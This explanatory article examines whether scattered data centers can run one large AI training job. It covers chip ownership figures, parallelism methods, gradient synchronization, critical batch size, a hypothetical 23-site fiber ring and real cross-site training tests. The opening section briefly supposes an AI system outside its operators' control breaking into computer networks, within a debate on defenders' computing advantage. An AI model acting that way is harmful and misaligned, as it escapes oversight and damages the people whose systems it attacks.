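# Combining geographically dispersed data centers into one large AI computation

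## Why a total of chips is not one computer

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers full of accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Combining dispersed data centers means making accelerators in several places, perhaps thousands of kilometers apart, work on a single calculation. Developers have a practical reason to try, which is electricity. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from a research organization that tracks AI computing, gives the example of a company that cannot find 10 gigawatts of power in one location and divides the work among ten sites of one gigawatt each. (A site here means one data center or campus whose accelerators share a fast local network.)

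The same question comes up in a dispute about defense against dangerous AI. Suppose a criminal group, a hostile state or an AI system outside its operators' control is using AI to break into computer networks. Some people argue that the defenders should have the advantage because they have more computing power, so they can train stronger models and run more copies of them for longer. The attackers would have to steal, rent or buy their accelerators, whereas established companies own most of the world's supply and governments can direct those companies by law.

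A few companies do own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The objection concerns the next step, from owning the chips to using them. Nobody can point "the world's supply" at a task. The accelerators stand in a great many places, and the links between those places are much slower than the links inside them. If a task needs all its accelerators to exchange results constantly, the number that counts is how many stand together, and the worldwide total is beside the point. (Attackers face the same limit, probably in a worse form. Ten thousand hijacked machines on ordinary internet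 connections are not one computer either.)

### How scattered the chips are

Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, multiples of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the unit as an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. For combining data centers, its main limitation is that it leaves out the network between chips, so a million H100-equivalents in one data center and a million spread over a continent give the same total.

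In December 2025 Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centers, such as the one that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Newer estimates raise both numbers:

| Date | Operating worldwide (H100-equivalents) | Largest site | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 16 million | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 2.9% |
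| End of March 2026 | about 20 million | New Carlisle, 690,000 | 3.4% |
| November 2026 | about 40 million (extrapolated) | Colossus 2, 1,112,000 | a little under 3% |

The site figures come from Epoch AI's running record of the largest data centers and, for Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, from its November 2026 ranking. The worldwide figures are less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from sales of about 20 million H100-equivalents through 2025 and assumes that chips begin operating a quarter of a year after they are sold. If the lag were two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running at the end of 2025, and New Carlisle's share would rise to roughly 4%. *Largest AI Data Center*, a later Epoch AI analysis, uses the one-quarter lag for March. The November total is a rough projection. Epoch AI expected the stock to about triple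 in 2026, as it had in 2025, and eight months of growth at that rate would raise the total from 20 million in March to about 40 million. Shipments have been large. According to Epoch AI, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, nearly twice the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

On any of these figures, the largest site holds between 2% and 4% of the total. That share barely changes because the largest site has grown at nearly the same pace as the total. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a total that triples in a year doubles about every seven and a half months.

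Even the single-site number may overstate what one job can use. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, as a rule of thumb those less than 10 km apart, as one data center whether or not a network joins them. An operator may also run many jobs at once or divide a facility among customers, as Epoch AI notes in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For example, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users of that data center: Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor and the owner, SpaceXAI.

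Most of the world's accelerators are also already in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts the big owners' work into renting chips to other firms, supplying their own AI laboratories, and running products such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts. The developers of the most advanced models have less computing power than the ownership figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among them, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. That was more than three times what the largest site then held, so OpenAI's computing power must have been spread across several sites. A government that wanted those chips for an emergency would have to interrupt existing work. An order or a contract could free the chips, but it would not make the links between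 sites any faster.

A single site can still be very large. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the largest data center at the time, could do 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The original run took 90 to 100 days. Sites will also keep growing. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects that the site will have about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2028. If a defender's task fits inside one such campus, it hardly matters that the other chips are scattered. But the tasks people want to run are growing too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projected in late 2025 that, if the trend in training runs continued, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than double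 what Colossus 2 has now.

### What the accelerators are doing

The way AI models are trained explains why some work is hard to spread out. An AI model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. DeepSeek v3, a language model from China, has 671 billion of them. Training adjusts these parameters in steps.

In each training step, the accelerators run a batch of data through the model (the forward pass) and measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones. They then work backward through the model to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass and produces the gradient, a list of changes with one entry per parameter. The accelerators apply those changes, and the next step begins with the slightly altered model. Epoch AI estimates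 that DeepSeek v3 went through about 235,000 such updates.

The difficulty is that training steps must run in order. Step 500 starts from the parameters that step 499 produced, so a developer cannot give step 499 to Iowa and step 500 to Texas and run both at once. The developer can instead divide the batch. Each group of accelerators calculates a gradient from its share of the data, and the groups then combine their gradients so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. This exchange, a form of synchronization, ordinarily happens at every step, and each time the groups must pass around a list with one number for every parameter in the model.

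Developers usually divide training into two stages. In pretraining, which comes first and usually takes longest, the model learns from a very large body of data, such as text from the web. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model for particular tasks or behavior, such as answering questions helpfully or writing working code. Inference is the use of a model to produce outputs, such as chatbot replies. Replies to different people don't depend on each other, so a company can process their requests on different continents. A single reply from a large model may still need several accelerators working closely together, but those can be in one room. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to inference and the other half to research and training.

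The time needed to send data over a network link depends on the link's bandwidth, which is the number of bits it carries per second, and its latency, which is the time even the smallest message takes to arrive. Take two sites joined by 1,000 km of optical fiber with a bandwidth of one terabit (a trillion bits) per second. Light travels about 200,000 km per second in fiber, so the first bit needs at least 5 milliseconds to cross. A terabyte of data is 8 terabits, so it needs about 8 seconds. If the owner lays a second, identical link, the terabyte takes about 4 seconds, but the first bit still needs at least 5 milliseconds because it travels the same distance.

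### From exam papers to pianos

Computer scientists call a job embarrassingly parallel if it divides into pieces that can be worked on separately, with the results combined only at the end. Marking a thousand exam papers is close to this. Ten teachers in ten towns can take a hundred papers each, and a slow postal service between the towns does little harm. Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins for medical research, works on a similar principle with volunteers' computers, so the total computing power was what mattered. At its peak, that total was about 2.4 billion billion operations per second, more than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined at the time, according to Epoch AI.

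Carrying a piano down a staircase is the opposite case, because the movers must be together to respond to one another's every shift in weight. In tightly coupled computing work, the accelerators likewise need one another's results within each step of the calculation, often many times. Such work requires a tightly coupled cluster, in which the connections are fast enough for those exchanges. Defensive tasks fall at both ends of this range and in between. Searching a large collection of programs for security flaws is much like marking exams, while pretraining a new model by the ordinary method is closer to moving the piano.

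Even the exam papers are not perfectly divisible. The teachers have to agree on a marking scheme before they start, and someone has to compile the grades afterward. Extra teachers do not shorten those stages. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that this kind of remainder limits what parallel machines can achieve, and the result now bears his name. Let $p$ be the fraction of a job, measured by the time it takes on one machine, that can run in parallel, and let $N$ be the number of machines. Amdahl's law gives the speedup as

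$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \dfrac{p}{N}}$$

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one machine and 95 of those hours can be divided among machines, so that $p = 0.95$. With 100 machines, the divisible part shrinks to 0.95 hours, but the other 5 hours remain. The job takes 5.95 hours, a speedup of about 17. With 1,000 machines, it takes just under 5.1 hours. The additional 900 machines save 51 minutes, and no number of machines can bring the speedup above 20.

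Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, so its limit matters less when the job can grow. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with larger machines tend to take on larger problems, and that the part of the work that can't be divided often stays about the same size while the rest grows. A defender with a hundred times as many accelerators might examine a hundred times as much software in the same week. The limit restricts the defender most when they need one particular result soon.

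For distant sites the formula is too generous in another respect, since it leaves out the time that machines spend exchanging results. If $c$ stands for that time, as a fraction of the job's length on one machine, and no calculation goes on during the exchanges, the speedup becomes

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \dfrac{p}{N} + c}$$

If a job takes one site 100 hours and divides perfectly among ten, each site has 10 hours of calculation to do. If the exchanges add another 10 hours, the whole job takes 20, as long as it would take five sites with no exchanges. Adding more sites may lengthen the job, because $c$ can rise with $N$ while the saving from each new site gets smaller.

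How large $c$ is depends on the job as well as on the cable. Across the two sites joined by 1,000 km of fiber, a job that sends a terabyte once an hour spends about 8 seconds of that hour on the transfer, a loss of 0.2%. A job that needs the same transfer after every 8 seconds of calculation, and must wait for it, loses half its time. A third job might send only a few bytes but need a reply within one millisecond. It cannot run across the two sites, because the round trip takes at least 10 milliseconds and adding more fiber would not shorten it. Even with the same accelerators and the same distance, whether the two sites can serve as one computer depends on what the parts of the job must exchange, how often, and by what deadline.

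## What one training run demands of the network

During a training step, accelerators exchange some kinds of results thousands of times and others only once. A developer can choose which of these exchanges cross between sites, and that choice largely determines how fast the link has to be.

### One step, from text to update

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The model consists of layers, each of which transforms these lists and passes the results, called activations, to the next. In the forward pass, activations move from the first layer to the last. In the backward pass, information about the error moves from the last layer to the first, and each layer's share of the gradient is complete once the backward pass has gone through that layer.

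Avesani, Gu and colleagues calculate in *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 processed about 3.2 million tokens per training step, the equivalent of 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The accelerators cannot hold the activations for so many tokens in memory, so they work through smaller portions, called micro-batches, and add up the gradients. In the tutorial's example of a small model with 128 million parameters, a single GPU works through 16 micro-batches before it updates the model. With eight GPUs, each works through only two, but must then combine its 256-megabyte gradient with those of the other seven before the update.

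Large models do not fit on one accelerator either. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, describes the training of a model with 535 billion parameters. Its parameters, gradients and other training records fill about 8.6 terabytes, the memory of more than 40 of the GPUs in that run. Developers therefore divide the model itself (model parallelism) as well as the data. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, compare the main methods by what they divide and when the accelerators must communicate:

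| Method | What it divides | What accelerators exchange | How often | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | The calculations inside a layer | Partial results | Several times per layer, for every micro-batch | Within a server or rack |
| Expert parallelism | Specialized blocks inside a layer | Token data, out and back | In every layer with such blocks, for every micro-batch | Within a server or rack, sometimes across a cluster |
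| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | Activations and their gradients | At each boundary between groups of layers, for every micro-batch | Across a cluster, possibly between sites |
| Data parallelism | The batch of data | Gradients | Once per step | Across a cluster or between sites |

### Exchanges inside every layer

Most of a layer's work consists of multiplying activations by large tables of parameters. Tensor parallelism splits each table among several accelerators, which must combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. According to Avesani and colleagues, this typically takes two group-wide exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which makes 384 exchanges per micro-batch. If the accelerators were separated by 1,000 km of fiber, each exchange would take at least 5 milliseconds, so they would wait about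 1.9 seconds per micro-batch even if the link had unlimited bandwidth. With 16 micro-batches in a step, they would wait about half a minute.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a layer contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Wojdyla's model uses eight of its 384 selectable experts per token, so only about 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters are active at a time for each token. The accelerators hold different experts, so they send each token's numbers to the chosen experts and return the results, then repeat the traffic in reverse during the backward pass.

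Wojdyla considers a batch of about 4.2 million tokens on one rack of 64 GPUs, with 3,072 two-byte numbers per token. Sending each token to eight experts moves about 206 gigabytes per layer, or 3.2 gigabytes per GPU, and the experts' results are just as large. Inside the rack, Nvidia's NVLink connections give each GPU 7.2 terabits per second (Tbps), so sending its share takes about 4 milliseconds. Over the InfiniBand network between racks, at 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) per GPU, the same share takes 64 milliseconds. If half the experts were at another site, this one rack would need 0.8 seconds per layer to send its tokens there over a 1 Tbps link.

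Even within a cluster, engineers keep this traffic between nearby GPUs. Tao and colleagues normally spread a set of experts over only the eight GPUs that share NVLink in one server, and they avoid tensor parallelism because its exchanges would compete for the same connections. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025), a study of training across data centers, concludes that tensor and expert parallelism are poorly suited to long-distance links, which leaves pipeline and data parallelism.

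### Pipeline parallelism and the square-cube law

Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and runs them on different GPUs. GPT-3's 96 layers could run as eight stages of 12 layers, with one GPU per stage. Each stage passes activations forward to the next and later sends gradients back to the previous one. Only neighboring stages communicate, and the amount they send does not depend on how many layers each stage contains.

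The weakness is idle time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch reaches it, and the slowest stage sets the pace for the rest. Distance makes this worse. In a common schedule that Chen and colleagues analyze, the number of times the longest chain of dependent calculations crosses between sites is roughly proportional to the number of micro-batches, so modest delays at each crossing can add up to a long one by the end of the step. On a supercomputer with artificially slowed connections, their method of reordering the work cut training time by up to 33.6%.

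Pipelines should also cope better as models grow, because the calculation in each stage grows faster than the amount of data it sends. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law. In the paper's simplified model, each stage multiplies two tables of numbers with $n$ rows and $n$ columns and sends the result onward. The multiplication takes about $n^3$ operations, but the result contains only $n^2$ numbers. If the layers become twice as wide, each stage has eight times as much to calculate but only four times as much to send, so a given link can keep the accelerators busier.

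Ryabinin and colleagues tested this with one stage per server and 0.5 Gbps connections, a speed some homes have. With the narrow layers of a small language model, the GPUs were busy 18% of the time. With layers as wide as GPT-3's, they were busy 82% of the time, or 60% when each round trip took an extra 100 milliseconds, roughly the delay between continents. The trend matters more than the percentages, because the tests used V100 GPUs from 2017, and faster chips finish their calculations sooner and so need faster links to stay equally busy.

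### Data parallelism and all-reduce

In data parallelism between sites, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites don't need to exchange data until they combine their gradients at the end of the step. Within each site, the developer can still use tensor, expert and pipeline parallelism to fit the copy onto the available accelerators.

Sites usually combine their gradients with an all-reduce, which adds them up and gives every site the total. The sites often form a ring, because sending every gradient to one central site would make that site's links a bottleneck. With four sites, each site cuts its gradient into four pieces. In the first round, every site sends a different piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes the sum on in the next round. After three rounds, each site has the total for a different piece. Three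 more rounds pass these totals around the ring until every site has all four.

Each site has then sent six quarter-length pieces, or one and a half times its whole gradient. With $D$ participants, each sends $2(D-1)/D$ times its gradient, always less than two full gradients. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses a version that runs around the ring in both directions at once, so each direction of a link carries slightly less than one full gradient.

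Data parallelism has several advantages for distant sites. It needs only one synchronization per step, and the developer can give each site a share of the data that matches its computing power. Because every site has the whole model, the sites can also work alone for many steps between synchronizations. Sites in a pipeline cannot, because none can finish even one micro-batch without the others, and a hardware failure at one site stops them all.

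Fully sharded data parallelism, a popular variant of data parallelism, saves memory by splitting the parameters among accelerators, which then gather each layer's parameters whenever they need them. Tao and colleagues explain that in the standard form, the accelerators repeat this gathering for every micro-batch. The method is useful within a site, but between sites it would create much of the frequent traffic that ordinary data parallelism avoids.

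### How long one synchronization takes

A simple approximation gives the time for one synchronization:

$$T_{\text{sync}} \approx \frac{G}{W} + L$$

Here $G$ is the size of the gradient in bits, $W$ is the bandwidth in each direction and $L$ is the propagation delay, the time a signal needs to travel the distance. Take a model with a trillion parameters. Training software often uses 16 bits for each number in the gradient, so the sites must send 16 trillion bits. The table compares three links, assuming that each step takes 5 seconds to calculate and that no calculation goes on during the exchange:

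| Bandwidth | Time to send the gradient | Share of time spent calculating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Gbps | 3,200 seconds (53 minutes) | 0.2% |
| 25 Gbps | 640 seconds (11 minutes) | 0.8% |
| 100 Tbps | 0.16 seconds | 97% |

The slowest link in the table is realistic for rented computers. Chen and colleagues measured 1.4 to 5 Gbps between cloud regions, with delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds. For data centers up to about 40 km apart, they list commercial equipment that carries 200 Gbps per port, and an operator can use many ports at once.

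Propagation delay hardly matters for data parallelism. Over 1,000 km, it adds 5 milliseconds to an exchange that takes 160 milliseconds even on the fastest link. Data parallelism suits long distances because it is limited mainly by bandwidth, which a developer can buy.

On slower links, though, a pipeline can do better. Chen and colleagues simulated the training of Llama 3 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, in two data centers. Pipeline parallelism was up to three times as fast as data parallelism at 32 Gbps, and the difference became negligible above about 8 Tbps. The speedup at 32 Gbps has little practical value, since the gradient alone would take more than 200 seconds to send and a third of that is still a long wait. More usefully, at about 500 Gbps the pipeline took only 1.3 times as long as an ideal run in one data center. Pipelines may therefore be the better choice on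 links of middling speed, at least for a few sites, since the study covered only up to about four data centers.

The square-cube law doesn't help data parallelism, because as a model gets larger, its gradient grows in proportion to the calculation per token. Mixtures of experts do less calculation relative to the size of their gradient, which covers all the parameters while each token uses only a few. Wojdyla's model needs about as much calculation per token as an ordinary model with 23 billion parameters, but its gradient is 23 times as long as that model's. Adding accelerators doesn't help either, since it shortens the calculation but not the exchange. To get more calculation per exchange, the developer has to put more data into each step.

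### Why steps cannot grow without limit

Larger batches reduce communication. For a fixed amount of data, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps and therefore the number of synchronizations. But the model may learn less from the same data.

The gradient from one batch estimates how the parameters should change, much as an opinion poll estimates what a country's people think. A poll of 1,000 people is much more accurate than a poll of 100, but a poll of a million is hardly more accurate than one of 100,000. Similarly, extra tokens improve the estimate when the batch is small but are mostly redundant when it is very large. The critical batch size is roughly where the benefit of adding tokens begins to fall sharply.

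Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, define it more exactly. Let $D_{\min}$ be the smallest amount of data, in tokens, with which a model can reach a chosen quality, and let $S_{\min}$ be the smallest number of steps. With batch size $B$ and critical batch size $B_{\text{crit}}$, the data and steps needed are

$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad S = \frac{D}{B} = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

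At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps. Making the batch ten times larger than this cuts the number of steps by 45% but increases the data needed, and therefore the computation, 5.5-fold.

The trillion-parameter run therefore cannot compensate for the 5 Gbps link simply by using larger batches. To keep the 3,200-second exchange to 5% of the calculation time, each step would have to calculate for 64,000 seconds, about 18 hours, and process 12,800 times as much data as the 5-second step. If the original batch was at the critical size, the whole run would need about 6,400 times as much data and calculation to produce an equally good model.

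### Measurements of the critical batch size

The limit varies from run to run. Bergsma and colleagues fitted their formulas to results from hundreds of models and found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data, whatever the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found almost the same relationship using different data and training methods. So a run with 100 times as much data can use batches about ten times as large, but it will also need about ten times as many steps, and therefore about ten times as many synchronizations.

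Epoch AI used this result to estimate the length of a step in its design for a 10-gigawatt training run. The run uses 2,000 trillion tokens, for which the square-root trend gives a critical batch size of about 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek v3, for comparison, used at most 63 million tokens per step. At that critical batch size, the run takes about 1.8 million steps, so the developer must complete one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days. However, this estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence. One of the larger models that Bergsma and colleagues used to check their trends trained on about 100 billion tokens, 1/20,000 of Epoch AI's figure.

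Later work supports the basic picture but suggests that the exact limit depends on how developers train:

- *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the limit at different points within a run. It was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then leveled off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the limit rose, the researchers trained a model with a billion parameters to slightly better quality in 43% fewer steps.
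- *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compared two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. At large batch sizes, the newer one, Muon, needed less data than the widely used AdamW to reach the same quality.
- *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. The best results differed by at most 0.004 in loss, the standard measure of a model's prediction error, so all these batches were below the critical size.
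- *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise fits a formula in which the number of steps falls much more slowly beyond the critical size, and warns that the largest feasible batch can be a poor choice.

The leveling-off in the first of these studies is a reason for some caution about Epoch AI's extrapolation. The two results don't contradict each other, because Bergsma and colleagues compared whole runs of different lengths, while the later study followed the limit within individual runs. Better optimizers and batch schedules could plausibly cut the number of synchronizations by half or more, but a 5 Gbps link would require cutting it by a factor of thousands.

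### Hiding the exchange behind calculation

The sites can keep computing while they communicate. The backward pass finishes the last layer's gradient first, so the sites can start exchanging it while still computing the gradients of earlier layers. Epoch AI deliberately leaves this overlap out of its estimate to keep the estimate pessimistic.

The number of micro-batches limits how much of the gradient exchange can overlap with computation. The sites add up gradients over all micro-batches, so the totals become final only during the last backward pass. If a 5-second step consists of 16 micro-batches, that pass takes only about 0.2 seconds. This is long enough to hide most of the 0.16-second exchange at 100 Tbps, but a link with a tenth of the bandwidth would leave the accelerators idle for well over a second. The sites could start earlier by exchanging gradients after every micro-batch, but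 then they would send the full gradient 16 times per step.

Pipelines can also hide delays by working on one micro-batch while another is in transit. In tests by Chen and colleagues, when the schedule had extra memory and a larger batch, a delay caused mainly by latency added about 6% to the time per micro-batch, while one caused mainly by low bandwidth added about 33%. However, the larger batch leaves less room below the critical batch size.

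Overlapping communication with calculation can also slow the calculation, because both compete for parts of the same chip and its connections. Tao and colleagues ran expert calculations during communication between two servers and found that the calculations took 23% to 27% longer. When enough of the chip was assigned to communication, the two tasks together still finished about a quarter sooner than they would have one after the other. But when the researchers used overlap across a whole expert layer, the forward pass took 6% longer than without it. These tests involved expert traffic inside one cluster, so the percentages may not apply to gradients sent between sites.

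Overlapping the exchange with the calculation can save no more time than the calculation takes, so on the 5 Gbps link it would save at most 5 of the 3,200 seconds. To remove the rest, the developer needs a far faster link or a training method that synchronizes far less often.

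## Synchronizing every step over dedicated fiber

A developer who can get a fast enough link does not have to change the training method. The sites combine their gradients after every step, just as accelerators in one building would, so distance should not affect the quality of the finished model. The developer does have to pay for the network, and the accelerators may sit idle while they wait for data to cross it.

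### A design for 23 sites

In 2025 Epoch AI worked out what such a network would look like for a training run about 100 times larger than any at the time. It listed 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data center next to each one. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the data centers, which together would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 51,000 racks of 72 GPUs, or 3.7 million GPUs.

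The imaginary model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 30% of peak speed, the racks could do the calculations in about 100 days. Epoch AI chose pure pretraining as a worst case. In practice, a developer would probably spend much of such a cluster's time on work that is easier to divide, such as generating training data.

With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each of the run's 1.8 million steps has about 4.8 seconds for calculation. Epoch AI wanted synchronization to add no more than 5%, or about a quarter of a second per step. The design uses links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) in each direction, a petabit being 1,000 terabits. The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, and a signal needs 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, so

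$$T_{\text{sync}} \approx \frac{72 \times 10^{12} \times 16}{6 \times 10^{15}} + 4{,}800 \times 5 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.192 + 0.024 \approx 0.22 \text{ seconds}$$

The switches at all 23 sites add less than a millisecond. Even if calculation stops during the exchange, the run takes 105 days instead of 100.

Six petabits per second (Pbps) is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but the racks could keep such links full. The smallest site has about 1,530 racks, and their network ports can send 44 Pbps in total. That is enough for a link to each neighbor, with plenty left for traffic inside the site.

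The network costs far less than the data centers it connects. Installing cable underground costs about 53,000 dollars per kilometer, mostly for the installation work rather than the fiber. One pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 Gbps, so a link needs about 120 pairs, which add 6,700 dollars per kilometer. The whole ring costs about 290 million dollars and the switches another 120 million, for a total of 410 million. The data centers would cost about 90 billion dollars to build, and the racks another 150 billion.

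This estimate is probably too low. Epoch AI leaves out amplifiers, which it expects to add less than 5 million dollars, and doesn't list transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back, among the costs. Each link has 7,500 channels with a transceiver at each end, so the ring needs 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed 10,000 dollars each, they would cost about 3.5 billion dollars, more than eight times as much as everything else in the network. Even then, the network would cost less than 2% as much as the buildings and racks.

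*GeoPipe* (2025), a study of training over a 120 km link, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centers impractical because they cost too much and use their bandwidth inefficiently. Epoch AI's design does use bandwidth inefficiently, since its fiber would be idle about 96% of the time. Whether the cost is prohibitive depends on how many GPUs a company has. A 1,000 km trench costs 53 million dollars, more than the price of a thousand of the GPUs in Epoch AI's design. That is a minor expense for a company with millions of GPUs, but it makes no sense for one with a few thousand.

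### If the batch is smaller or a link breaks

The design's most uncertain number is the batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. With a smaller batch, the sites have less to calculate in each step but the same gradient to exchange. The table keeps the amount of training data fixed and assumes that no calculation goes on during the exchange:

| Tokens per step | Calculation per step | Length of the run at 6 Pbps | Bandwidth needed to keep the delay to 5% |
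|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 4.8 seconds | 105 days | 5.4 Pbps |
| 550 million | 2.4 seconds | 109 days | 12 Pbps |
| 275 million | 1.2 seconds | 118 days | 33 Pbps |
| 63 million (DeepSeek v3's maximum) | 0.27 seconds | 179 days | Impossible |

The design tolerates a fairly large error in the assumed batch size. If the usable batch is only a quarter of what Epoch AI assumed, the run takes 18 days longer than it would with no delay. The developer could buy faster links, but the smallest site's racks can send only 44 Pbps, which is too little to fill two 33 Pbps links. Epoch AI suggests having other equipment add up the gradients, which would halve the load on the racks. Keeping the batch at 1.1 billion tokens would be worse, because by the formula of Bergsma and colleagues, a batch four times the critical size needs 2.5 times as much data as one at the critical size.

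In the last row, 5% of the calculation time is 14 milliseconds, but the signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the run would take 109 days. But the GPUs would probably become a bottleneck before the fiber did, because spreading 63 million tokens over 3.7 million GPUs leaves only 17 tokens each.

If one link is cut completely, the ring becomes a chain. The sites can add up their gradients toward one end and send the totals back the other way. Each link still carries about one gradient in each direction, but the signal delay roughly doubles. The exchange then takes about 0.24 seconds, which hardly slows the run. If a link instead loses half its bandwidth, the exchange takes 0.41 seconds for every site, because the whole gradient has to cross that link. A week of this would delay the run by about six hours.

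A second complete cut is much more serious because it divides the sites into two groups that cannot reach each other. One group could continue alone, because every site has the whole model, but it would have to process the other group's share of each batch. Otherwise all 3.7 million GPUs would wait for a repair.

Network customers already worry about this. CBINEWS's *AI建设潮推高光网络设备价格，交付周期最长拖到18个月* (2026), a Chinese trade report on a white paper by the network operator RETN, says that customers who were once satisfied with two long-distance routes now expect four or more. Extra routes help only if they run through separate ducts, since one excavator could cut all the fibers in a shared duct.

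### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

*Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* (2025) describes Nvidia's test of step-by-step synchronization on real hardware. Nvidia's engineers first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago. They then repeated the training with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away.

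The gradients crossed between the cities in a hierarchical all-reduce, which has three stages:

1. The GPUs within each site add up their gradients, and each ends up with the site's total for one slice.
2. The two sites exchange these slices and add them together.
3. The GPUs within each site share the finished slices until all have the full result.

Only the second stage uses the long link, and each site sends one combined gradient instead of a separate one from every group of GPUs. The engineers also split the transfers into chunks so that calculation could continue during them.

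Training across both sites ran at just over 96% of the speed of training in Chicago alone. The GPUs achieved 49% of their theoretical peak, compared with 51% in the single data center. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for 1,000 km of fiber. This is probably because cables rarely follow a straight line and equipment adds delay.

This is good evidence that distance alone doesn't ruin synchronized training. It is weaker evidence for Epoch AI's design, which has about 1,200 times as many GPUs and a model that uses only one in 18 of its parameters for each token, whereas Nemotron-4 340B uses all of them. Over the same link, both differences would make the exchange take up a larger share of each step. Nvidia doesn't report the link's bandwidth or the run's length, so it's hard to say how much bandwidth the 96% required or how the setup would handle failures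 over months of training.

### Idle time when a model spans several sites

Microsoft researchers studied the connections that cloud customers usually get, which are much slower than the link in Nvidia's test. In *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*, Palak, Reddy and colleagues (2024) used pipeline parallelism between sites and data parallelism only within them.

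With existing software and a delay of 40 milliseconds between sites, the training program sent data at only 0.29 Gbps, because it used a single connection, which slows down as the delay grows. One set of activations took about 2.5 seconds to reach the next site, and communication took up around 90% of each step. The GPUs holding the later layers sat idle even between micro-batches.

The researchers' system, Atlas, opens several connections at once, which raised the speed to 5 Gbps at any distance they tried. It also makes parallel copies of the pipeline take turns sending. Suppose each of three copies needs 10 milliseconds to calculate a micro-batch and 30 milliseconds to send the result. Normally all three send at once, and the next site waits 30 milliseconds. In Atlas, the first copy uses the fast local network to spread its data over the servers of all three, which together send it in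 10 milliseconds. The second copy then does the same. The total bandwidth is unchanged, but the next site can start sooner and then receives work as fast as it can process it.

Atlas trained up to 17 times as fast as the older systems, mostly because of its extra connections. When Palak and colleagues gave the older systems the same connections, Atlas was at most 1.82 times as fast. Its GPUs were still busy only about 45% of the time. A companion system, BubbleTea, used the idle time to process chatbot users' prompts, which raised the figure to 94%. This saves money but doesn't shorten the training.

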